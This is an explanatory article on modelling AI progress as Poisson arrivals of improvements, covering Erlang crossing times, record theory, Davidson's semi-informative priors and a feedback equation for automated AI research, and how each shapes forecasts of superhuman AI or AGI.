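# Poisson-process models of AI progress and the timing of superhuman systems

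## What it means to model AI progress as random arrivals

Poisson-process models of AI progress treat it as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. An improvement is any single advance that makes AI systems more capable, such as a better training method. Writers also call these improvements ideas, insights or breakthroughs. The mathematics comes from the Poisson process, a standard description of random events such as radioactive decays or calls reaching a telephone exchange. Forecasters can use these models to estimate a probability distribution over the date when AI will outperform the best humans at some set of tasks.

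The more familiar method is to fit a smooth curve to measured capability and extend it until it reaches the level of interest. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how widely such a forecast can differ from one based on separate breakthroughs. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had fitted an exponential curve to its results, which climbs ever more steeply towards 2029. The paper's alternative combines two S-shaped contributions, one from base models and one from reasoning, and flattens out in the near future unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The paper assumes this plateau rather than demonstrating it, and AI systems kept improving after it appeared. But in this approach, the forecast depends on when the next improvement arrives and how large it is.

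On this second view, a graph of capability looks like a staircase, flat between improvements and vertical at each one. Some other technologies do follow this pattern. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) drew on about 1.74 million product records for electronic components and traced the best performance on 29 measures in detail. They counted an advance as substantial when the frontier improved by more than about 26 per cent from one observed year to the next, and 77.8 per cent of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Their data are annual, so several small gains within one year would look like one step, and findings about electronic components may not apply to AI systems. Their more general point does apply, because the same long-run growth rate can result from many small gains or from the same total gain packed into a short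 interval.

### The Poisson process

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines the process by its waiting times. The wait for the first arrival, the wait from the first to the second, and so on are all independent of one another, and all follow the same exponential distribution:

P(wait > x) = e^(−λx)

The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of arrivals per unit of time, and the average wait between arrivals is 1/λ. If improvements arrive at a rate of three a year, the average wait is four months. Individual waits vary a good deal, and 37 per cent of them are longer than the average.

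The number of arrivals N(t) in a period of length t then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(N(t) = n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

At three improvements a year, this formula gives a 5 per cent chance of a year with none, a 22 per cent chance of exactly three and an 8 per cent chance of six or more. The mean and variance of the count are both λt, which gives a rough check on any historical record of improvements. A variance in yearly counts well above their mean suggests clustering or a changing rate, while one well below it suggests that improvements arrive on something closer to a regular schedule.

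The exponential distribution is also memoryless, which is the property with the oddest consequences for forecasting:

P(wait > t + x, given wait > t) = P(wait > x)

MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates memorylessness with buses. If a bus arrives as in a Poisson process, a passenger who has waited fifteen minutes should expect to wait as much longer as when they reached the stop. Neither of the other two buses in the example behaves this way. One runs exactly every 16 minutes, so the same passenger will board within a minute. The other often breaks down, so fifteen minutes without a bus may mean that the remaining wait is very long.

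The LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One contributor expected a bump in probability within two decades if ordinary progress in deep learning suffices, but no bump anywhere if AGI requires a major scientific breakthrough, since the breakthrough "could've happened yesterday". The second case describes a memoryless process. The discussion also notes that under any distribution other than the exponential, the fact that AGI has not yet arrived should change one's expectation of when it will. Memorylessness holds only for a forecaster who knows λ, because one who is unsure of the rate can still learn from a long wait.

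There are two arguments for modeling AI progress as a Poisson process. The first divides the year into very short slots and gives each the same small, independent chance of an improvement. As the slots get shorter, the number of improvements in the year approaches a Poisson distribution. The second argument, which is probably better suited to research, combines many sources. If fifty research groups each produce an important improvement about once in ten years, on whatever schedule, together they produce about five a year. Two improvements that fall close together will nearly always come from different groups, so the combined stream is close to a Poisson process even if no single group's output is. This holds only to the extent that the groups are independent, which they are not when they copy one another's methods or wait for the same new chips.

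The rate λ measures improvements per year, not per attempt. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) counted frontier records, which are attempts that beat every earlier one, in nine systems and found that records accumulate more slowly than attempts. If AI research behaves the same way, a steady yearly rate requires people or machines to make more attempts each year than the year before.

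### From arrivals to a crossing time

Let a threshold lie k equal improvements above today's capability. The crossing time T is the date at which capability first reaches it, counted here in years from now. The kth improvement has arrived by time t exactly when the number of arrivals by t is at least k, so the count formula yields the distribution of T directly:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − Σ (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!, summing over n from 0 to k − 1

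The total wait for k improvements follows the Erlang distribution, which A. K. Erlang developed for telephone traffic. Its mean is k/λ, the sum of k waits that average 1/λ each. The waits are independent, so their variances also add, giving a variance of k/λ² and a standard deviation of √k/λ. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore 1/√k. This means relative uncertainty depends only on how many improvements still have to arrive.

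An answer to the forum question *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* proposed the Erlang distribution, which describes the time until k Poisson events have happened. Another answer noted that the research group AI Impacts had used a gamma distribution for its 2022 survey of experts. The gamma distribution generalizes the Erlang by allowing k to be fractional.

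A worked example shows how much k matters. In all three rows below the expected crossing time is three years.

| Improvements needed | Arrivals per year | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of crossing within 1 year | Chance of still waiting after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 years | 0.15 to 9.0 years | 28% | 14% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 year | 1.6 to 4.8 years | 0.4% | 0.7% |
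| 36 | 12 | 6 months | 2.2 to 3.9 years | about 1 in 60 million | about 1 in a million |

With one improvement to go, an average wait of three years is close to useless as a predicted date. The crossing has a better than one-in-four chance of happening in the first year, and a one-in-seven chance of taking more than six. With thirty-six to go, each step is so small that progress looks roughly like a line, and a forecaster who extended that line would land near the right date. Capability rises at the same average speed in every row, so a forecaster can't tell from average speed alone which row applies.

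The rows also differ in how a forecaster should revise the expected date. In the one-improvement case, suppose nothing has arrived after two years. The wait is memoryless, so the expected remaining wait is still three years, and the expected date moves from year three to year five. In the nine-improvement case, suppose four improvements have arrived by then, when the forecaster expected six. Five remain, at an average of three a year, so the expected date moves only to about year 3.7. Each single wait is still memoryless, but the forecaster can observe progress through the list.

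These results depend heavily on k, but k has no natural value. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version in which each improvement speeds up the next. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, they acknowledge that what counts as one idea is a modelling choice, and they warn that combining several exponential waits generally gives a wait that is not exponential. In the nine-improvement case, a historian might group the nine into three "major" improvements of three steps each, then model the major ones as a Poisson process at one a year. The mean would stay at three years, but the relabelling alone would raise the standard deviation from 1 year to 1.7.

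### Improvements of unequal size

An improvement usually multiplies a system's capability by some factor, so modellers take logarithms, which let them add improvements together. Li and colleagues plot software capability in doublings. On that scale, a 10 per cent improvement is 0.14 doublings, and a threshold at eight times today's level is three doublings away, or 22 such improvements. Modellers could also use the length of task that AI can complete or a composite index of test scores. The choice of scale matters because equal steps on one may be unequal on another.

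Real improvements also differ in size. If J stands for the size of one improvement on the logarithmic scale, drawn at random and independently each time, the running total is a compound Poisson process. After time t its mean and variance are

mean = λt E[J], variance = λt E[J²]

where E denotes the expected value. The square in the second formula gives large improvements a weight out of proportion to their number. Take ten improvements a year of 0.1 doublings each: capability doubles once a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings. Now let nine in ten be worth 0.05 doublings and one in ten be worth 0.55. The average is still one doubling a year from ten improvements, but the standard deviation is 0.57. The large ones, which arrive once a year on average, supply 55 per cent of the progress and 93 per cent of the variance. The year is as uncertain as if only about three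 equal improvements had been due in it.

A long list of improvements does not by itself make progress predictable. If a few of them account for most of the capability gain, the effective k is small. The exact crossing time is also harder to calculate than when all improvements are the same size, because the last improvement may push capability well past the threshold. Modellers often have to estimate the crossing time by simulation.

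### Where the superhuman threshold lies

Anyone forecasting a date for superhuman AI has to specify what the system must be able to do, because the mathematics does not set that threshold. Here, a superhuman system is an AI that outperforms the best humans at a stated set of tasks. Li and colleagues instead calculate when capability becomes infinite in their idealised model, and they state that this is not a separately defined capability threshold.

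The stated set matters because AI has overtaken people in some fields well before others. In mathematics, it has solved at least some research problems that the best mathematicians had not. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled, though the case without an external force is a separate question. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error.

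In the same months, AI was not yet superhuman at running an AI research programme. By mid-August OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation, but its report still described human steering and bottlenecks as important. Someone who forecasts when AI will be superhuman at proving hard theorems, however, may be predicting something that has already happened.

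Suppose three fields each need one improvement of their own, and each improvement arrives independently at the rate in the three-year example, 1/3 a year. The combined rate is then one a year, so AI becomes superhuman in the first field after one year on average. It becomes superhuman in the last field after 5.5 years on average: one year for the first arrival, 1.5 more for the second and three more for the third. The average wait for "superhuman AI" therefore differs by 4.5 years depending on whether the phrase means superhuman in any of the three fields or in all of them.

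## The steady-rate view, with a known or an unknown rate

The simplest Poisson forecast assumes that improvements will keep arriving at the same rate every year. Researchers probably find the easiest improvements first, which should slow arrivals, but the number of people and computers working on AI grows every year, which should speed them up. The best argument for a steady rate is that these effects can cancel out. Record theory, the branch of probability that studies record highs and lows, shows when they do.

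### How growing effort can give a steady rate

AI research can be modeled as a series of independent attempts, with the quality of each drawn at random from the same distribution. An attempt is an improvement only if it beats every earlier one. Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains that the nth attempt does this with probability 1/n, because each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so a forecaster can use it without knowing how common good ideas are.

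If effort stays constant, improvements become rarer. The first thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records on average, and the first million only about 14.4.

If the number of attempts grows by a constant factor a each year, the latest year's attempts eventually make up a constant share, (a − 1)/a, of all attempts so far. This share is also the chance that the best attempt so far comes from the latest year, which makes it the chance of a record that year. If attempts grow fourfold a year, the chance is 75 per cent every year. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) credits the result to Yang, who derived it in 1975 for a growing population of athletes.

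The same reasoning works for attempts that arrive continuously. Let R(t) be the number of attempts per year at time t and K(t) the total number made so far. A new attempt beats the frontier with probability of about 1/K(t), so

arrival rate of improvements = R(t) / K(t)

When attempts grow exponentially at rate g, this ratio settles at g. Fourfold yearly growth means g = ln 4, or 1.39 improvements a year, with an average of just under nine months between them. A Poisson process with this rate gives a 25 per cent chance of no improvement in a year, which agrees with the yearly calculation. *On the records* (2017) gives Yang's matching result that the waits between records approach an exponential distribution after many records. Krug adds that a record in one round does not change the chance of a record in any other. So in this model, improvements arrive as a Poisson process at a constant rate,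 even though each one takes more attempts to find than the last.

The arrival rate depends on how fast effort grows, not on its size, so a field with ten times as many researchers but the same growth would have the same rate. The rate would therefore fall if growth stopped. If attempts stayed at today's yearly level after a long period of fourfold growth, the rate would fall from 1.39 improvements a year to 0.58 after one year and 0.17 after five.

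Growing numbers may not be the whole explanation. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8 per cent between one Olympic Games and the next, which would give each event only a 7 per cent chance of a record at each Games, but athletes broke records much more often. Krug reports that Ballerini and Resnick then tried a model in which average performance rises steadily from one round to the next, which also gives a constant record rate in the long run. AI researchers learn from earlier work, so their attempts probably get better as well as more numerous. Either kind of growth can produce a steady rate, although these models require attempts to be independent of one another, and real research attempts are not.

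### From steady arrivals to steady growth

A steady flow of improvements doesn't guarantee steady growth in capability, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. Whether this happens depends on the distribution of ideas, and particularly on how rare the very best ones are. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea has a quality above x is

P(quality > x) = x^(−β), for x of at least 1

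where β is the tail exponent. With a tail exponent of 2, one idea in a hundred is better than 10 and one in ten thousand is better than 100. A higher exponent makes outstanding ideas rarer.

If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, the factor by which a successful idea beats the frontier has the same distribution however far the frontier has already moved. The economist Samuel Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, proves that no other continuous distribution has this property. With a tail exponent β of 2, half of all improvements raise capability by less than 41 per cent, but one in four at least doubles it and one in a hundred multiplies it by ten or more. On a logarithmic scale, the average improvement is 1/β.

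Average growth is then the arrival rate times the average size, or g/β. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) derives this formula from Kortum's model. In the example, 1.39 improvements a year times an average size of 0.5 gives 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so capability doubles once a year on average while the number of attempts quadruples.

Improvements have Poisson arrivals and independent sizes, but this isn't quite a compound Poisson process, because a large improvement delays the next. Suppose an improvement quadruples capability. With a tail exponent of 2, the next attempt has only a sixteenth of the earlier chance of beating the frontier, and it takes two years of fourfold annual growth in attempts to make up the difference. The dates of improvements alone would look like a constant-rate Poisson process, and the long waits after large improvements would be visible only if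 sizes were recorded too.

Log capability becomes a true compound Poisson process if the pool of ideas improves along with the frontier. *Innovation as a search process*, a short derivation from Kortum's model, assumes that researchers learn from each advance and direct their search towards better technologies, so that the worst idea they consider stays at a fixed fraction of the best found so far. Each new idea then has the same chance of beating the frontier, regardless of the size of the last improvement, and a constant number of researchers is enough to produce improvements at a constant rate.

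These two versions can have the same steady arrival rate and still differ greatly in how uncertain their forecasts are. If both have 1.39 improvements a year and average growth of one doubling a year, the time to reach a threshold ten doublings away has a standard deviation of about 11 months when researchers search a fixed pool of ideas, and nearly four years when the pool improves with the frontier. In a fixed pool, a lucky run of improvements slows later progress until growing effort catches up, so capability stays close to its trend. In an improving pool, a lucky run puts capability permanently ahead of the trend.

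### What patents show about the arrival rate

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) seeks to explain why research employment had risen sharply over forty years while inventors obtained patents at a roughly constant rate and productivity growth neither rose nor fell. If each researcher produced a fixed number of inventions, the number of patents should have risen with the number of researchers. In Kortum's model, researchers can patent only ideas that beat the state of the art. These become harder to find as the frontier advances, so a constant flow of patents requires a growing research workforce. If ideas follow a Pareto distribution, a constant flow of patents gives constant productivity growth.

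In the 1990s, a steady rate seemed to fit the patent record well. Jones notes that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. The fit looks worse now, because the US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to US inventors. A change in patent law could explain part of this rise, and a patent from 2020 may not represent the same amount of progress as one from 1980. Jones therefore also looks at a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. The yearly number of breakthroughs rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

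Jones proposes a different explanation for steady growth. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients can form 2^N combinations, so the number of possible ideas grows far faster than exponentially. The economy can then grow at a steady percentage rate even if outstanding ideas are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution, as they are in a normal distribution. Improvements arrive more and more often in this model, but each is a smaller percentage gain than the last. Jones concludes that the evidence fits the combinatorial model better than Kortum's, but admits that all available measures of innovation are flawed.

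Steady exponential growth in AI capability is therefore weak evidence of a steady arrival rate, because a constant number of large improvements each year can produce the same curve as a growing number of small ones. A steady arrival rate also doesn't always produce exponential growth. If the quality of ideas follows a thin-tailed exponential distribution and the number of attempts grows only exponentially, records still arrive at a constant rate, but capability rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth falls toward zero.

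The example's tail exponent of 2 is also low by the standards of the wider economy, which makes growth faster. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1, which implies an exponent above 10. At an exponent of 10, fourfold annual growth in attempts would raise capability by only 15 per cent a year. Nobody has established that ideas in AI follow the same distribution as ideas in manufacturing, and AI capability and economic productivity are different quantities. Still, the comparison shows how much the growth rate depends on the exponent.

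The blogger Scott Alexander gives an informal version of the steady-rate argument for AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that later breakthroughs may be harder to find but argues that a field usually gains researchers over time, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expects AI to advance faster than this because its research workforce has grown at an unprecedented pace. Record theory supports the argument for a roughly constant rate. It supports the expectation of faster progress only if research effort will grow at a higher percentage rate than it did in the period used to estimate the arrival rate, since a larger workforce growing at the old percentage rate would leave the arrival rate unchanged.

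### Counting the insights that remain

To turn an arrival rate into a date, a forecaster must also know how many improvements are still missing. The Median Group, a research group, tried to estimate this from the history of the field in a model it first released in 2018. Its researchers listed the major technical insights in AI and their discoverers. They counted only advances that let AI do more without using more resources, so that growth in computing power would not inflate the list.

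According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an insight had to be at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural-network design for handling sequences, to make this list. The Median Group fitted a straight line to the cumulative number of insights since 1945, which amounts to assuming a constant arrival rate. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches the total, which gives a date.

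The forecast depends mostly on the guess about what fraction of the insights has already been found. Suppose for simplicity that the count started from zero in 1945 and that 73 years of steady progress had produced a fraction f of the insights that AGI requires. The remaining time is then 73 × (1 − f)/f years. If researchers had found half the insights by 2018, the rest would take another 73 years. If they had found nine-tenths, the rest would take eight years, and if they had found only a tenth, 657 years. Random variation in the arrival times matters much less. With a hundred insights still to come, the Erlang formula gives a relative uncertainty of only 10 per cent.

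A user who doesn't want to name a fraction can choose a Pareto distribution instead, which leaves a substantial chance that most of the insights are still missing. Epoch AI lists the resulting forecast as a 4 per cent chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100. The median date falls after the year 3000.

Epoch AI says the straight line could be wrong in either direction. It is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if rising investment speeds up discovery. Record theory partly defends the line, because under it these two errors cancel if research effort grows exponentially. But we can't get the number of missing insights from record theory or from a list of past discoveries. Epoch AI's staff divided a total weight of 1 among five model-based forecasts according to how much they trusted each, and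 gave this one 0.03.

### One or two breakthroughs to go

Many people who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI think that only a few breakthroughs are missing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects that the first AGIs may still use deep learning, but not large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. On views like these, AGI might need only one or two more breakthroughs. A forecaster who also assumes a rate of breakthroughs can then use the Erlang formula to calculate the probability of AGI by a given date.

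If AGI needs two breakthroughs, and they arrive once every two years on average, the expected number of arrivals in two years is 1. The chance that both arrive in that time is

P(T ≤ 2) = 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1) = 26 per cent

The table extends this calculation to other assumptions.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average time between them | Chance within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
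| 1 | 2 years | 63% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 2 years | 26% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 | 5 years | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 5 years | 6% | 26% | 59% |

A belief that AGI needs new breakthroughs therefore doesn't imply that it is far away. Even the most cautious row gives a probability above 50 per cent within ten years. But the probability of AGI within two years ranges from 6 to 63 per cent, and people who disagree about it might all say AGI is "one or two breakthroughs away".

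History gives only a loose idea of the rate. Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to modern language models has neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Three landmarks in the sixteen years after 2010 suggest a rate of about one every five years, but the gap before 2010 was 43 years and the latest was only two. The shortening gaps might mean the rate is rising, or that recent advances look more important now than they will in retrospect.

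### When the rate is unknown

A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the model by starting with a range of possible rates and letting the evidence narrow it. Consider a single breakthrough that has not yet happened. The simplest starting point is a flat prior, which treats every value of the rate λ as equally plausible. At rate λ, the chance of waiting T years without success is e^(−λT), so a long wait makes high rates unlikely. After those T years, the forecaster's probability density for λ is Te^(−λT). Averaging over all possible rates gives

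P(none in the next t years) = ∫ e^(−λt) × Te^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

The chance of success is then one half within the next T years and one quarter within the next T/3 years.

This forecast has a much longer tail than one with a known rate. After nine years without a breakthrough, the flat prior implies an average rate of one breakthrough in nine years. If that rate were known for certain, there would be a 90 per cent chance of success within 21 years. With the flat prior, it takes 81 years, because the true rate may be very low. The average wait under the flat prior is infinite, and every further year without success lowers the estimated rate.

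Astral Codex Ten uses the same rule, calling it Lindy's Law. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander expects an equally revolutionary paradigm in another nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so he expects something as important in another sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance of it within about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should take the next few years seriously.

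This calculation uses only the time since the last success, which wastes information if there have been several. If n successes occurred in T years, the flat prior gives

P(none in the next t years) = (T / (T + t))^(n + 1)

With three landmarks in sixteen years, the chance of at least one more within three years is 50 per cent, twice what Alexander's rule gives for a successor to the transformer. Part of the gap arises because the broader list includes advances that Alexander might not consider as important as the transformer. A forecaster has to decide which past events count as successes before using the formula.

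The Median Group's Pareto prior gives a very similar formula. If insights accumulate steadily and the total number needed has a Pareto distribution, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is T/(T + t) raised to the power of the Pareto exponent. With T counted from 1945 to 2018 and an exponent of 0.23, the chance of AGI is about 3 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 16 per cent by 2100. These figures are close to the forecast Epoch AI lists. The flat prior corresponds to an exponent of 1 and would give 14, 30 and 53 per cent for the same years. The Median Group's late dates therefore depend more on the choice of prior than on the list of insights.

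### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to apply this reasoning to AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI, and asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

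Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, the discrete version of the flat prior. It divides time into trials, here calendar years, with the same unknown chance of success in each. If every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the probability of success in the next trial after N failures is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was 20 per cent. The continuous formula, 16/(64 + 16), also gives 20 per cent.

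Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given the founders of AI a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. Those starting probabilities are too high for an ambitious technology, and they make later forecasts too high as well.

Davidson therefore replaced the flat prior with a family of beta distributions, which let the forecaster choose how hard the problem looked at the beginning. One input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. Another is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to this initial estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/X and v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

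v / (vX + n)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 when the prior has one virtual success, but only to 1/110 when it has ten. Under either prior, the number of trials until success follows a beta-geometric distribution.

Davidson preferred one virtual success, for which the result is easy to interpret. The chance of no success in the next m trials is

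(X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1)

This is nearly T/(T + t) with X years added to the time already waited. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecaster in 2020 reasons as if 364 years had passed without AGI instead of 64, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 20 to 4 per cent.

The formula also explains why the report concludes, surprisingly, that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it soon. Those 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent would need to have thought it extremely difficult before research started.

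The first-trial probability is thus the most important input, but it can't be measured directly. Davidson looked at comparable cases, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, past technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. These suggested a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Davidson acknowledged how subjective the choice of comparisons was and warned that others using the framework would get different results.

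### Trials in years, researchers or compute

A calendar year is an odd unit for a trial, since far more AI research took place in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the field's accumulated researcher-years, or as a 1 per cent increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so these definitions put more trials in the years before 2036 and raised the probability of AGI.

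| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The researcher-year definition is related to record theory. If attempts are proportional to researcher-years, each 1 per cent increase in the total has the same chance, about 1 per cent, of producing a new record. Davidson similarly assumes that each such increase has a constant chance of producing AGI. Record theory gives the chance of an improvement, but the chance that an improvement amounts to AGI remains unknown.

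For the central forecast, Davidson gave an initial weight of 30 per cent to each definition and the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He also gave some weight to counting from 2000 instead of 1956. The forecast was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Plausible inputs gave a chance of between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

### The objection from partial progress

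Davidson's model treats AGI as a single success that either happens or doesn't. But research makes visible progress along the way, and a forecaster who can see that AI has mastered language but not, say, long projects would seem to have relevant information that the model leaves out. According to Epoch AI, Davidson recognised that the framework ignores how close AI already is to AGI, and that its near-term probabilities were too high for 2021, when AI systems were clearly much less capable than AGI.

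Davidson replied by testing versions in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, including some in which researchers must complete them in order. In these versions, AGI was much less likely in the early decades of the field, but the probabilities for 2036 were similar because Davidson made no assumption about how many of the achievements were complete by 2020. Davidson also argued that the trials need not be literally real as long as the final distribution over the total effort required is reasonable, and that the beta-geometric family is flexible enough to express most reasonable views.

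The reply works only if the forecaster can't observe the separate achievements. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs three achievements in order, that each takes 20 years on average, and that 64 years have passed without AGI. A forecaster who knows only this should give a 37 per cent chance of AGI within the next 16 years. One who also knows that two of the three are complete should say 55 per cent, and one who knows that none are should say 5 per cent. Adding steps to the model therefore makes little difference unless the forecaster knows which steps are complete, in which case it can affect the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

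Davidson presents the framework's result as a starting point, to which a forecaster should add other evidence. The steady-rate model with an unknown rate is most useful as a starting point when the forecaster has little information about progress so far or doesn't trust that information.

### What has happened since these forecasts

Neither forecast can be checked yet. Epoch AI gives their probabilities of AGI by 2030 as 4 per cent for the Median Group and 6 per cent for Davidson, so AGI by then would be strong evidence against both, but its absence would be only weak evidence in their favour.

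The weakness of counting trials by the calendar has since become clear. Six more years without AGI would lower Davidson's calendar-year estimate for 2036 from about 4 to just under 3 per cent, whether AI had improved enormously in those years or not at all. Expectations within the field have moved the other way. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that the founder of Google DeepMind had narrowed an earlier forecast to two to three years.

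Counting trials in compute would have captured some of the change, but forecasters also underestimated how fast compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson and the researcher Ajeya Cotra both underestimated yearly growth in effective compute, which combines the hardware used in training with algorithmic efficiency. In any model where more compute means more chances of success, underestimating this growth makes the forecast too late.

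The Median Group's model has a different problem, because it excludes progress that comes from using more computing power. The group thought such progress could not continue without new insights. Two of the landmarks on Astral Codex Ten's list came after 2018, which is not far from the steady rate of the preceding years. But Alexander also observes that language models still improve with scale, and a count of insights leaves those gains out.

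Davidson's later work dropped the assumption that a forecaster knows nothing about partial progress. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates the compute needed to train AGI and assumes that AI systems take over part of the research before AGI arrives. In that model, earlier progress changes the speed of later progress, which a constant arrival rate rules out.

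## The feedback view, in which each improvement speeds up the next

A steady arrival rate is a poor assumption if AI systems do AI research, because a better system is a better researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers described the feedback with an equation from economics. Li and colleagues turned that equation into a random process, which gives a distribution of dates instead of a single one.

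### The feedback equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the idea production function, a standard formula in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how capable or efficient AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the amount of research labour. λ, earlier an arrival rate, now measures the returns to research labour, so doubling the labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. β, earlier the tail exponent of a Pareto distribution, now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality divides the percentage growth from a given amount of labour by 2^β.

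If the number of human researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, this equation eventually gives steady exponential growth, much as Kortum's model does. This no longer holds under full automation, because the amount of research labour then depends on software quality. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional, so E = kA for some constant k.

The assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A is easiest to justify if A measures how efficiently a system runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce) and that a day of research takes about 500,000. The chips could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need about as much computation to run as today's. Halving the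 computation per token would double that to 40 million. The assumption is weaker if A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system of a given ability, because an improvement then produces better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in this case.

Substituting kA for E gives the feedback equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

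The percentage growth rate is cA^ε, so growth speeds up as software improves if ε is positive and slows down if ε is negative. Economists usually express this condition using the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Since ε = β(r − 1), growth accelerates exactly when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has a threshold of 1 but generally differs from λ/β.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.39. When software quality doubles, the automated workforce doubles too, which on its own would make percentage growth 2.6 times as fast. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which cuts growth roughly in half. Overall, growth becomes 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

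### Infinite progress in finite time

Let A₀ be the starting software quality and g = cA₀^ε the initial growth rate. For positive ε, the solution of the feedback equation is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε), where T* = 1/(εg)

The bracket shrinks to zero as t approaches T*, so A rises to infinity at a finite date, the explosion time. If software quality initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, g is 0.154 a month and T* is 16.65 months. Software quality rises about sixfold in the first half of that time. It has risen about 375-fold after 15 months and more than 170,000-fold after 16.5 months.

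At r = 1, growth stays exponential and there is no such date. When r is below 1, software quality still rises, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

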